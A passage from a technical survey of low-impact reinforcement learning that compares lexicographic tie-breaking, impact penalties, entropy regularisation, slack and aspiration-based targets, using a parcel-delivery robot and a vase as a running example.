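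Shakerinava and colleagues extend Hausner's theorem to decisions made step by step. They add an axiom of memorylessness, which holds that past events don't affect the ranking of what may come next, except that some events end the process and make all continuations equally good. The utility of an event $e$ followed by a sequence $\tau$ then has the form

$$u(e \cdot \tau) = r(e) + \Gamma(e)\, u(\tau)$$

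where $u$ and $r$ are lists of numbers and $\Gamma(e)$, a matrix, replaces the discount factor. All entries of $\Gamma(e)$ above the diagonal are zero, so future impact can never count towards reward, although future reward may count towards the lower-ranked number. If the diagonal entries are below 1, the fundamental theorem still holds, with $Q^*$ now a list that the agent compares lexicographically. At least one deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state.

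The more common way to handle two objectives is a *constrained MDP*, in which the agent maximises reward while keeping an expected cost below a limit. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that such an agent may have to randomise, and that its best policy may depend on where it starts. In the parcel example, suppose route B is closed and the owner tolerates an average of half a broken vase per day. Route A exceeds the limit and route C earns 0.6561, but a robot that chooses between them by coin toss meets the limit and earns 0.733. If the robot instead starts half its days on a different, harmless task, it can take route A on every delivery day and still average half a vase, so its best choice at the same fork changes.

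A constrained agent also violates independence. It prefers route C to route A, because A exceeds the limit, but it prefers an even mixture of A and C to C alone.

### Learning both values from experience

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities has to estimate reward and impact by trial and error. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) adapts Q-learning to do this. The agent keeps one table of action values for each objective. Among the actions whose estimated reward value is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best, it chooses the one with the lowest estimated impact. When it updates an impact value, it assumes that it will follow the same rule later.

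Skalse and colleagues prove that this agent converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if it keeps trying every action in every state and meets some standard conditions. They also require $\tau$ to be positive but smaller than the difference in value between any two actions in the same state. The result covers tie-breaking because the proof needs $\tau$ to be smaller only than every nonzero difference, although the condition read literally excludes exact ties, where the difference is zero.

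A designer usually can't know that smallest difference in advance. Skalse and colleagues show that, for any tolerance $\tau$, the long-run loss of reward is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.1 when $\tau$ is 0.01 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. A similar bound holds for the second objective, but not for a third without further assumptions, because a slightly wrong choice on the second can change the third by any amount.

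They also give a version for policies represented by neural networks. It trains the network on the first objective and, more slowly, on the second, while allowing the first to fall only a small tolerance below the level already reached. The algorithm enforces this limit with weights that rise whenever the first objective drops too far. In random MDPs with 256 or 512 states, learning time grew less than proportionally with the number of objectives.

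#### When random tie-breaking spoils the estimates

Learning several values at once can create a problem that doesn't arise with reward alone. *Value Function Interference and Greedy Action Selection in Value-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2024) demonstrates this with an agent that has three objectives. Its utility is twice the first minus the product of the other two. The agent first moves to state B or state C, then makes one more choice.

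| State | Result of the next action | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| B | $(7,-1,-5)$ | 9 |
| B | $(7,-5,-1)$ | 9 |
| C | $(8,-3,-3)$ | 7 |
| C | $(0,-5,-5)$ | −25 |

The agent should go to B, where both actions are equally good. But if it picks between them at random, the value it learns for going to B is their average, $(7,-3,-3)$, which has a utility of 5. The agent therefore goes to C and gets a utility of 7 instead of 9.

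Vamplew and colleagues ran 100 trials for each of many combinations of learning rate and exploration. When the agent always chose the first of the tied actions, it ended up with the wrong policy in 1,493 fewer trials than under random tie-breaking, almost 30 per cent of the total. Always choosing the last one worked nearly as well. With either fixed order, though, most trials still went wrong under some settings.

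An exact lexicographic choice avoids this problem if reward and impact both add up over steps. Two actions that remain tied after both comparisons have the same reward and impact values, so averaging them changes neither value. A tolerance weakens this protection, because actions that count as tied can then have different values, and small errors can move an action in or out of the tied set. Vamplew and colleagues report previously seeing slow and unstable learning with a lexicographic method that used thresholds.

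### Ties that the agent cannot detect

The main weakness of exact tie-breaking is that it depends on an equality the agent can rarely observe. Suppose two routes have the same true value, but the parcel robot estimates from experience that route A is worth 0.8101 and route B 0.8099. It keeps only route A and never considers the vase. On another training run, the errors might favour route B. Estimates with continuous random errors almost never agree exactly, so in practice the robot breaks the tie at random.

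This is less of a problem when the agent has an exact model. If all the probabilities and rewards are fractions, so are the optimal values, and a computer can compare them exactly. With ordinary computer arithmetic, rounding may still make tied values differ slightly. For example, in most programming languages, 0.1 + 0.2 doesn't quite equal 0.3.

The usual remedy is to treat close values as equal. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses a tolerance so that an agent that has learned values of 0.999 and 0.998 for two equally good actions keeps both. It drops the tolerance for the last objective, because the remaining actions won't be compared again. It also suggests setting the tolerance separately in each state, for example at 10 per cent of the gap between the values of the best and worst actions.

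*List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows how unstable strict comparison can be. Its test environment is a chain of eight decisions, each between an action that succeeds with probability 0.52 and one that succeeds with probability 0.48. The agent estimates each probability from 40 samples, so the worse action looks better roughly a third of the time. Across training runs, the agent could end up with any of $2^8 = 256$ policies. Adding a tolerance to the comparison and taking the first acceptable action in a fixed order reduced these to a short list. An agent that ranked the acceptable actions by impact could gain the same stability if its impact estimates were reliable.

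The tolerance has to be larger than the errors to work, but then the agent also treats some real differences as ties and may give up reward. Skalse and colleagues suggest reducing the tolerance as learning proceeds. But if it shrinks faster than the errors, the agent may permanently exclude one of two equally good actions when it learns the impact values. Skalse and colleagues expect a very slow reduction to work in practice but don't prove it.

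#### When no computation can settle the question

Even with unlimited data and time, some idealised agents can't always settle whether two actions tie. Leike studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. No program can calculate AIXI's action values exactly, but a program can produce approximations that converge to them. If one action is better than another, their approximate values eventually stay in the right order, but if the two tie, the order may keep switching forever as the values converge.

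Leike's theorem on tie-breaking uses a hierarchy that ranks problems by how far they lie beyond ordinary computation. If the optimal values are at one level, some optimal policy is at most one level higher, and the extra level comes from testing for ties. AIXI's policy is not "limit computable", meaning that no program can make a series of guesses that is sure to settle on the right action. But an agent that only needs to come within some fixed $\varepsilon$ of the best value has a limit computable policy.

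Even when the environment is fully known and computable, Leike gives only a limit computable method for finding an exactly optimal policy, though he shows that a program can compute a nearly optimal one outright. An agent that uses low impact to break ties faces the same obstacle, because if it can't confirm a tie, it doesn't know whether it may consider impact.

### Impact first, reward second

The opposite order ranks low impact above the task. The agent first finds the policies with the least impact, then chooses the one among them that earns the most reward. With the impact numbers used above, the two orders compare as follows:

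| Situation | Reward first | Impact first |
|---|---|---|
| All routes open | takes route B | takes route B |
| Route B closed | takes route A and breaks the vase | takes route C |
| Only route A open | takes route A and breaks the vase | stays at the door |
| All routes open, but driving scuffs the floor | takes route B | stays at the door |

Ranking impact first protects the vase in the second and third rows, where the reward leaves no tie to break. But the last row shows that even the smallest impact then outweighs the whole task, so the robot is useful only if the impact measure ignores harmless changes or exempts the ones the task requires.

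Skalse and colleagues tested this order, with safety first and reward second, in three simulated tasks. In a grid with dangerous squares, one of their agents was the safest tested but earned no reward. Two others earned the most reward and were about as safe as most of the competing methods. At a busy road junction, every method caused about as many collisions as a driver acting at random, though the agents still learned to earn more reward. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, but it is a serious failure for a designer who ranked safety first, because the car heads for its destination without having learned to avoid crashes.

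Estimation errors also have the reverse effect under this order. If the agent compares noisy impact estimates exactly, random differences between them decide every choice and the agent ignores the task.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks five objectives in order: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having low impact, and doing the task. Nayebi, its author, combines them in a weighted sum, with weights far enough apart to enforce the order. If the task's utility lies between $-B$ and $B$, the weight on low impact must be more than $2B/|c_{\min}|$ times the weight on the task. This ensures the right order only if $|c_{\min}|$ is the smallest impact above zero that any action can have. With $B = 1$ and a smallest impact of 0.01, the ratio must exceed 200. If impact can be arbitrarily small, no finite ratio is large enough, as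 one would expect from a preference that violates continuity.

For a single decision, Nayebi proves that small errors in the learned objectives or in planning cause only a small probability of failure. Failure means acting without approval, lying or having any impact that the measure counts. The bound on this probability grows in proportion to the errors and falls as the gaps between the weights widen.

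The version for many decisions is much weaker than it looks. It requires each safety margin to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the four safety weights plus $B$ times the task weight. The margin for low impact is smaller than the weight on low impact, which is the smallest of the four safety weights and therefore less than a quarter of $B_{\max}$. The condition can therefore hold only if $8\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is below 1, so the discount factor must be below $1/9$. The parcel robot's discount factor of 0.9 is far outside this range. Even within the range, the bound on the probability of failure grows at least ninefold with each additional step, so it soon exceeds 1 unless the errors are extremely small.

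## When a small penalty does the work of a tie-break

Most low-impact proposals, including attainable utility preservation, have no second stage. They subtract impact from reward, and the agent maximises

$$V(\pi) - \lambda\, C(\pi)$$

where $V(\pi)$ is the policy's value at the start, $C(\pi)$ is its total expected impact and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. In a finite MDP, a small enough positive $\lambda$ selects exactly the policies that the two-stage method selects. A designer can then get a tie-break from an ordinary learning algorithm by giving it the single reward $r(s,a) - \lambda\, c(s,a)$.

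### How small the weight must be

A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies. Let $\delta$ be the difference in value between an optimal policy and the best non-optimal deterministic one, and let $D$ be the difference between the largest and smallest impact among deterministic policies.

**Threshold.** *If* $0 < \lambda < \delta/D$, *the policies that maximise* $V - \lambda C$ *are exactly the optimal policies with the least impact.*

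To prove this, take an optimal policy $\pi^*$ with the least impact and any non-optimal deterministic policy $\pi$. Switching from $\pi^*$ to $\pi$ reduces the reward by at least $\delta$ and the penalty by at most $\lambda D < \delta$, so $\pi$ scores lower. Two optimal policies have the same $V$, so the penalty alone ranks them. If impact adds up over steps, randomising cannot raise the score, because $V$ and $C$ are both linear in the visit frequencies.

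The proof concerns value at the start, so it doesn't apply to states the agent never reaches. A designer who wants the right choice everywhere can give every state some probability of being the starting state.

The bound is also cautious. A policy $\pi$ can overtake $\pi^*$ only if it has less impact, and only when $\lambda$ reaches

$$\frac{V(\pi^*) - V(\pi)}{C(\pi^*) - C(\pi)}$$

The true threshold is the smallest of these ratios, which is the least reward the agent must give up per unit of impact avoided.

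### The vase at different prices

If a broken vase counts as an impact of 1, no matter when it breaks, and everything else counts as 0, then route A scores $0.81 - \lambda$, route B scores 0.81 and route C scores 0.6561.

When route B is open, every positive $\lambda$ selects it. No policy has less impact than route B, so there is no ratio to compute and $\lambda$ has no upper limit. The cautious bound $\delta/D$, however, would have allowed only values of $\lambda$ below 0.1539.

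With route B closed, switching from A to C costs 0.1539 in reward and saves one vase. Any $\lambda$ below 0.1539 therefore selects route A, as the tie-break does, and any larger one selects route C. At exactly 0.1539 the two routes tie. (If the designer discounts impact as well, route A has an impact of 0.9 and the threshold rises to 0.171.)

| Routes open | Tie-break | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
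|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | B | B | B | B |
| A and C | A | A | C | C |
| A only | A | A | A | stays at the door |

Suppose route A broke a hundred vases instead of one. With route B closed, a tie-break would still select A, because any gain in reward, however small, outranks any amount of damage. A penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$ would not select A, because the threshold for $\lambda$ would fall to $0.1539/100$, or about 0.0015.

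A larger $\lambda$ prevents more side effects, but it can also keep the robot from doing its task. If every trip scuffs the floor, with an impact of 0.1, any $\lambda$ above 8.1 keeps the robot at the door even when route B is open. The same proof, with reward and impact swapped, shows that minimizing impact takes priority over reward when $\lambda$ is large enough. In the table, this happens for any $\lambda$ above 0.81.

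The threshold exists because a finite MDP has a smallest gap $\delta$. This is consistent with the result that no single number can express a lexicographic preference, which Shakerinava and colleagues carry over to sequential decisions, because that result concerns every possible lottery. If a designer has to fix $\lambda$ before seeing the building, some building will have a gap too small for that $\lambda$.

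### Exact regularisation

The same question arises in linear programming, where many solutions often tie. In *Nonlinear Perturbation of Linear Programs*, Mangasarian and Meyer (1979) added a small multiple of a second function to the objective. They proved that solutions of the new problem still solve the original one when the multiple is small enough if, for example, the second function is convex on a region extending slightly beyond the permitted points and the combined objective can't decrease without limit.

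Friedlander and Tseng (2006), in *Exact Regularization of Convex Programs*, call a penalty with this property "exact". They prove that a penalty is exact if and only if the second-stage problem, which minimises the penalty among the original solutions, has a Lagrange multiplier $\mu^*$. This multiplier measures how fast the penalty would fall if one gave up a little of the first objective. When the multiplier exists, the one-stage and two-stage problems have the same solutions for every positive weight below $1/\mu^*$. With route B closed, the robot gives up 0.1539 of reward to avoid one broken vase, so $\mu^*$ is about 6.5 and $1/\mu^*$ is the threshold found above.

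A linear program with a convex penalty always has a multiplier. The search for the best visit frequencies is a linear program, so the threshold also exists for convex impact measures that don't add up over steps. The courier from the earlier example would have tracked mud through the left or right corridor with equal probability, so a robot that goes left with probability $p$ has an impact of $|p - 0.5|$. If the corridors are equally good, every positive $\lambda$ makes the robot toss a coin, which is the least intrusive choice. If going left earns 0.01 more, a tie-break sends the robot left every time, and so does any $\lambda$ below 0.01. The bound $\delta/D$ fails here because both deterministic policies have an impact of 0.5, which makes $D$ zero, and the bound would wrongly allow any weight.

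A small penalty may not match the tie-break exactly when an agent chooses from a continuous range. Suppose a robot can swerve by any amount $x$ between 0 and 1, which lowers the expected damage from 1 to $1 - x$ and reduces reward by $x^2$. Under the tie-break, the robot never swerves, because only $x = 0$ gives the maximum reward. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 2, it swerves by $\lambda/2$, the value of $x$ that maximises $-x^2 - \lambda(1-x)$. No multiplier exists because the damage prevented per unit of reward lost is $1/x$, which grows without limit as $x$ approaches 0. But the penalty reduces reward by only $\lambda^2/4$, so a small weight still comes close to the tie-break.

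### Choosing the weight

Friedlander (2005), in *Exact Regularization of Linear Programs*, knew of no general way to compute the threshold without solving both stages, which would make the penalty unnecessary. He tested 26 linear programs, penalising the sum of the absolute values of their variables. The thresholds ranged from about 0.0000014 to 0.99, and a weight of 0.0001 was small enough for 85 per cent of the programs.

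He also passes on a practical suggestion to solve the problem with smaller and smaller weights until the solution stops changing. This procedure can stop too early. With route B closed, weights of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 all give route C, and the solution changes to route A only when the weight reaches 0.1.

In an MDP, the designer can make a better check by computing the resulting policy's value for reward alone, then looking for any state in which a different action would raise it. If there is none, the policy is optimal. It also has the least impact among optimal policies, because Friedlander and Tseng prove that any solution of the penalised problem that also solves the original one solves the second stage.

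A weight can also be too small. If estimation errors make route A look better than route B by 0.0002, as in the earlier example, any $\lambda$ below 0.0002 keeps the robot on route A, while $\lambda = 0.01$ moves it to route B. The weight must outweigh the errors in the estimated rewards but stay below the threshold. When the real differences in reward are no larger than the errors, no weight meets both conditions.

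Some designers want $\lambda$ to reflect how bad the damage is, so it need not lie below the threshold. In Turner and colleagues' assistance game, for instance, the weight depends only on how soon the human is likely to announce the true reward.

### A price on every action

The same reasoning applies to needless actions. Suppose every action except the null action carries a penalty of $\kappa$. The discounted number of actions can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, so any positive $\kappa$ below $\delta(1-\gamma)$ selects the optimal policies with the fewest discounted actions. For the parcel robot, this upper bound on $\kappa$ is 0.0154.

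The true threshold is much higher. The penalties for three actions on route B add up to $\kappa(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 2.71\,\kappa$, so the robot delivers the parcel and then stops if $\kappa$ is below $0.81/2.71$, or about 0.299, and never sets out if $\kappa$ is higher.

Mguni, Sootla and colleagues (2022), in *Timing is Everything*, study agents that pay for each action, such as investors with transaction costs or machines that wear out. Their method, called LICRA, splits each decision in two. One policy proposes an action, and a second policy decides whether to carry it out or do nothing. The agent should act when

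$$\max_{a \neq \varnothing}\left[r(s,a) - c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')\right] \;\ge\; r(s,\varnothing) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,\varnothing)\, V(s')$$

where $\varnothing$ is the null action, $c$ is now the cost of acting and $V$ is the best value after costs. At the desk after a delivery, the left side is $-\kappa$ and the right side is 0, so the robot stops.

This null action, unlike that of Tschantz and colleagues, lets the world keep changing, so the robot can stand still while it waits for a second parcel.

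Mguni and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying this comparison converges to the optimal value, and that a version of Q-learning converges to the right action values with probability 1. They extend the Q-learning result to values represented by linear functions and to agents with a fixed budget for actions. In a lunar-landing game, a motorway simulator and an investment problem, LICRA did better than standard learning methods. The theorems require a positive penalty for every action, but the penalty need not be small. They therefore guarantee the best trade-off between reward and penalties, and whether that trade-off acts as a tie-break depends on the threshold. A budget alone doesn't express a preference for fewer actions, since a robot allowed five actions could take route B and use the other two on boxes.

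*Lazy-MDPs* (Jacq, Ferret and colleagues, 2022) gives the agent a "lazy" action that hands the decision to a default policy, and penalises every other action. If the penalty is $\eta$, taking control is worthwhile only in states where the agent's best action beats the default policy's average by more than $\eta$. The aim is for the agent to use minimal effort and concentrate on critical decisions.

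When the default policy does nothing, the penalty $\eta$ for overriding it applies to every action. With another default, the penalty can favour intrusive behaviour. Suppose the default chooses between routes A and B by coin toss and moves boxes around after the delivery. Taking control never raises the robot's reward, so for any positive $\eta$ the robot always follows the default. It breaks the vase in half of its runs, and it moves boxes after every delivery because stopping would incur the penalty.

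### Entropy bonuses and default policies

Many learning algorithms already contain a small extra term that breaks ties, though its designers usually added it for other reasons. An *entropy bonus* rewards the agent for choosing unpredictably, which helps it explore. A more general version penalises the agent for departing from a default policy $\pi_0$, by subtracting $\tau$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

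$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}$$

in each state it visits. If the default chooses uniformly among a fixed number of actions, this is an entropy bonus apart from a constant.

Unlike a small impact penalty, this penalty never gives an exactly optimal policy unless every action is optimal. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the default gives every action some probability and that the agent can reach every state. The penalised problem then has a single best policy for each positive $\tau$, and that policy also gives every action some probability. This happens because the penalty's slope becomes infinite as an action's probability approaches zero. Mangasarian and Meyer had shown the same effect with a square root. For any positive $\varepsilon$, minimising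 $x - \varepsilon\sqrt{x}$ over $x \ge 0$ gives $x = \varepsilon^2/4$, while minimising $x$ alone gives 0.

However, Müller and Cayci prove that the error falls exponentially in $1/\tau$, apart from slower-changing factors. If the parcel robot's only choice is among the three routes and its default picks evenly among them, it takes the suboptimal route C in 2.3 per cent of runs at $\tau = 0.05$, and in about one run in ten million at $\tau = 0.01$.

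As $\tau$ approaches zero, the policy converges to the optimal policy with the smallest divergence from the default, averaged over the states it visits. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) proves this for finite MDPs in which at least one optimal policy has finite divergence.

A vanishing entropy bonus spreads the choice evenly over tied actions only if they lead to equally varied futures. Suppose route A, which breaks the vase, ends beside boxes that the robot can move freely, while route B ends beside boxes that it loses reward for moving. On route A, the robot can choose between two optimal actions at every step from the fourth onwards. Those choices have a discounted weight of $0.9^3/(1-0.9) = 7.29$, so the limiting policy prefers route A by $2^{7.29}$ to 1, or about 156 to 1. The robot therefore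 breaks the vase in more than 99 per cent of its runs, even though the extra choices on route A earn it no extra reward.

Jhaveri and colleagues saw this effect in a three-state test, where the learned policy settled on one of two equally good actions. To get an even spread, they use two weights: the agent chooses its actions with $\tau$ but estimates action values with a weight $\sigma$ that shrinks faster, such as $\sigma = \tau^2$. As both weights shrink to zero, the agent's policy approaches the default policy restricted to the optimal actions. With a uniform default, the parcel robot would break the vase in half of its runs.

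A default of doing nothing favours inaction, but it must leave some probability for other actions. If the default gives an action zero probability, taking that action incurs an infinite penalty for any positive weight $\tau$, so the robot never leaves the door. Suppose instead that the default does nothing with probability 0.99 and shares the rest among the other actions. After the delivery, copying the default incurs no penalty, so the robot moves a box about once in every hundred steps, whereas a penalty on each action would stop it from moving boxes at all.

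*The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a penalty that is closer to a measure of change. The penalty compares next-state probabilities under the agent's policy and the default, so two actions with the same effects count as the same. But it still measures how unusual a change is rather than how much damage it does. It doesn't distinguish routes A and B if the default takes them equally rarely. If the default takes route B nine times as often as route A, and the routes are otherwise alike, a robot with a vanishing penalty still takes route A and breaks the vase in one run out of ten.

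## Giving up some reward to gain more choice

Exact ties are rare, and estimation errors can make tied policies look unequal. With route B closed there is no tie, so the parcel robot breaks the vase to earn 0.81 instead of 0.6561. An owner who doesn't mind a slightly later parcel can give the robot *slack*, an amount of reward $\delta$ that it may give up to do less damage. The robot then looks for the policy with the least impact among those with a value of at least $V^* - \delta$.

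This changes one line in the pair of linear programs. Where the second program required the full reward $v$, it now requires only

$$\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, r(s,a) \ge v - \delta$$

With route B closed and a broken vase counted as an impact of 1, the result depends on the slack as follows:

| Slack $\delta$ | Runs on route C | Vases broken per run | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 0.81 |
| 0.05 | 32% | 0.68 | 0.76 |
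| 0.1 | 65% | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| 0.1539 | 100% | 0 | 0.6561 |

In the middle rows the robot chooses its route at random, because always choosing route C would lose more than the slack allows. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022) give a similar example in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* and add that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard.

Slack limits how much reward the robot can give up, regardless of how much damage that prevents. If route A broke a hundred vases, a robot with a slack of 0.1 would still take it in 35 per cent of runs. A penalty weight instead sets how much reward the robot will give up to save each vase, but does not limit the total loss.

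### A share of the slack for every state

*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) introduced a version of slack for a car that can drive itself on some roads. If the driver is tired, the planner prioritizes those roads, with no slack. Otherwise it prioritizes travel time, perhaps with some slack so that the route can include more roads where the car can drive itself.

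Their algorithm doesn't keep track of the total loss. In each state it keeps every action whose value is within a fixed amount $\eta$ of the best:

$$A_\eta(s) = \{a : V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a) \le \eta\}, \qquad \eta = (1-\gamma)\,\delta$$

To see why this keeps the total loss within $\delta$, recall that a policy's loss is the sum of its shortfalls $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$, each multiplied by the discounted number of times the agent takes that action. No shortfall exceeds $\eta$, and the discounted counts add up to $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. The loss is therefore at most

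$$\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma} = \delta$$

The bound allows for an agent that loses $\eta$ at every step forever, but the parcel robot makes only one decision that loses reward. A total slack of 0.1539 is enough for route C, but with a discount factor of 0.9 the slack in each state is only 0.0154, and choosing route C loses the full 0.1539 at the first step. The local rule therefore sends the robot down route A. To allow route C, the owner would have to set $\delta$ to 1.539, which is more than the robot can ever earn, so the bound would guarantee nothing.

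Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein showed in 2015 that the local rule can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy within the total slack, as Miura and colleagues report. In the parcel example, putting more vases on route A is enough to widen the gap.

A designer could ignore the bound and set $\eta$ to 0.1539 directly. Route C then becomes acceptable, but so does waiting at the door. One step of waiting lowers the best available value from 0.81 to $0.9 \cdot 0.81 = 0.729$, a loss of 0.081. If driving scuffs the floor, waiting has the least impact, so the robot waits at every step and never delivers the parcel. Each loss is within the allowance, but they add up to $0.081/(1-0.9) = 0.81$, the whole value of the task.

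Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same difficulty in a maze where the agent's first objective is to reach a goal and its second is to avoid bad tiles. They find that slacks small enough to come with a guarantee are usually too small to express what a user wants, while a larger uniform slack can't ensure that the agent reaches the goal.

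Replacing a relative threshold, such as "at most 20 per cent slower than the fastest route", with a fixed one, such as "arrive within 30 minutes", doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the fixed threshold equals the reward at the goal. With discounting, only the last step into the goal meets the threshold, so everywhere else the agent pursues the reward and ignores the bad tiles. Without discounting, every action meets it because the agent could still reach the goal later, so the agent may never go there.

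Tercan and Prabhu instead adjust the whole policy a little at a time. Once the first objective is above its threshold, they improve the second, steering each adjustment towards directions that don't lower the first. In a maze of this kind, 4 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in 90 per cent of episodes, which is better than never reaching the goal but still far from dependable.

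When the model is known, Miura and colleagues avoid these failures by applying the slack to the total cost. They find the lowest cost for the first objective, add the slack, and minimise the second cost under that limit. The limit can always be met because it is never below the lowest achievable cost. In a simulated search for survivors, the local method's results jumped as the slack changed, while the exact method traded rescue time against fuel gradually.

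The exact method is slower if the program has to consider every state. On one simulated racetrack, an ordinary linear program covering 74,636 states took 362 seconds, while a search that expanded only promising states generated 1,952 and found the optimum in 26 seconds. With three or more objectives, more slack on the first can improve the best result for the second, which tightens the limit that applies when optimizing the third.

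In *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022) use total slack to train agents that cope with faulty sensors. They prove that a policy that behaves the same way in every state is perfectly robust, since misreading the state can't change its behaviour. Such a policy is usually useless, so the slack has to be small enough to exclude it. The same problem arises with side effects, because the policy with the least impact is often to do nothing.

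### Learning which actions do damage

An agent can use slack well only if it knows which actions to avoid. Saisubramanian and colleagues start with an agent whose model covers the task but not side effects. The agent collects feedback and trains a statistical model to predict the penalty for actions it has no feedback on. It then plans again with the task as its first priority, using the slack to reduce the predicted penalty.

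They tested this on 15-by-15 grids in two domains. In one, the agent pushes a box to a goal as quickly as possible, and pushing it over certain surfaces incurs a side-effect penalty of 5 or 10. In the other, a car drives through puddles. Each move incurs a penalty of 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed, but crossing a puddle at high speed splashes water, which adds a side-effect penalty of 10 if a pedestrian is near and 5 otherwise. With a strict tie-break, the car would splash the pedestrian whenever the fastest route led through the puddle.

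| Feedback | How the agent uses it | Result when side effects were avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | learns the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions | large reduction with 500 queries |
| Strict approval | learns whether an action has any side effect | large reduction with 500 queries |
| Lenient approval | learns whether an action has a severe side effect | mild side effects remain |
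| Corrections | a person stops it and names an acceptable action | few samples needed |
| Demonstrations | treats every departure from the person's choices as harmful | unreliable, even with more demonstrations |
| Exploration | tries random actions in a simulator | worked with a moderate number of episodes |

The researchers also tested a weighted sum of reward and penalty, with the penalty learned from random queries. It did poorly no matter how many queries the agent made. With a perfect model of the side effects, it did much better, sometimes almost as well as an agent that knew all the side effects from the start.

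They choose the slack by solving the task twice, once with every action and once without the actions that cause side effects. The difference in value is the least slack that avoids all damage. For the parcel robot with route B closed, this is $0.81 - 0.6561 = 0.1539$. That figure is right for slack on the total, but the planning framework they describe converts a slack of $\delta$ into a per-state allowance of $(1-\gamma)\delta$, which, as above, would be too small for the robot to take route C.

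If the task can't be completed without side effects, a person must set the slack. The researchers set it at 15 per cent of the task's expected cost, because the computed slack had usually been below that when side effects were avoidable. Strict approval worked less well when side effects were unavoidable, because it doesn't distinguish mild side effects from severe ones and the agent has to choose between them.

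In the avoidable cases, they also varied the slack from 40 to 100 per cent of the computed value. More slack tended to reduce the side effects, while the cost of the task changed little. But they warn that an agent will use all its slack for even a slight improvement. In their example, giving up half the task's value avoids all side effects, but many owners would prefer to give up only a quarter and accept a penalty of 3.

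Slack also calls for a tie-break in favour of reward. With route B open and a slack of 0.1539, routes B and C both spare the vase, so a robot that considered only impact might take the longer one with no benefit. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore choose the policy with the most reward among those that do equally little damage.

Their learning method works only when each side effect follows immediately from a single action. For other side effects, and for damage the agent can't avoid, they propose having a person change the environment, for instance by removing the rug before the robot pushes a box across the floor. In the best case, every policy within the agent's slack then causes only tolerable damage, so the agent no longer has to rank them.

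### Aiming for enough instead of the most

An agent with slack still measures its reward against the maximum. An *aspiration-based* agent receives a target instead. *Aspiration-based designs 2: Formal framework, basic algorithm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the simplest case, in which the agent makes the expected total of some quantity equal to a given number. In a later version, the expected total can fall anywhere within an interval.

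The designers' main argument is that maximising reward usually leaves very few successful policies, whereas aiming for an interval of reward leaves a set with positive volume in the space of all policies.

The parcel robot's choice of route shows the difference. Its probabilities for routes A, B and C add up to 1, so every possible choice of probabilities is a point in a triangle. If $p_C$ is the probability of route C, the value is $0.81 - 0.1539\,p_C$.

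| Goal | Condition on $p_C$ | Shape of the successful set |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value | 0 | an edge of the triangle |
| Value of exactly 0.75 | 0.39 | a line across the triangle |
| Value between 0.7 and 0.8 | between 0.065 and 0.715 | a strip with an area |

The edge in the first row exists only because routes A and B tie. If their rewards differed slightly, the edge would shrink to a corner, while the strip would hardly change. An interval is therefore much less sensitive than a tie to small errors in the rewards. But the strip still contains policies that often take route A, so protecting the vase requires a second criterion for choosing among the policies in the strip.

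#### How the agent keeps its aim

The agent first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach from each state $s$, written $\underline{V}(s)$ and $\overline{V}(s)$, and the corresponding limits $\underline{Q}(s,a)$ and $\overline{Q}(s,a)$ after each action. It starts with a target interval inside the limits for its first state, then repeats four steps:

1. For each action, move the target interval as little as possible so that it fits between that action's limits, and narrow it if it is too wide.
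2. Choose one action whose interval has its midpoint at or below the target's midpoint, and one whose interval has its midpoint at or above it.
3. Pick between these two at random, with probabilities that make their midpoints average out to the target's midpoint.
4. After seeing the next state $s'$, place each end of the chosen action's interval at the same relative position between the limits of $s'$.

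If an end $e$ lies a fraction $\lambda$ of the way from $\underline{Q}(s,a)$ to $\overline{Q}(s,a)$, the fourth step replaces it with

$$e' = (1-\lambda)\,\underline{V}(s') + \lambda\,\overline{V}(s')$$

**Interval guarantee.** *If the agent's model is correct and the first target interval is achievable, the expected total lies within that interval.*

The third step keeps the average inside the target, because neither interval is wider than the target and their midpoints average to its midpoint. In the fourth step, the immediate gain plus $e'$ averages exactly $e$, because each action's lower and upper limits equal the expected immediate gain plus the expected lower and upper limits of the next state, respectively. Applying both facts backwards from the end gives the guarantee.

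The guarantee covers only the expected total, so an agent told to bring home fourteen apples could toss a coin and bring home either none or twenty-eight. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) therefore suggests low variance as one criterion for choosing actions.

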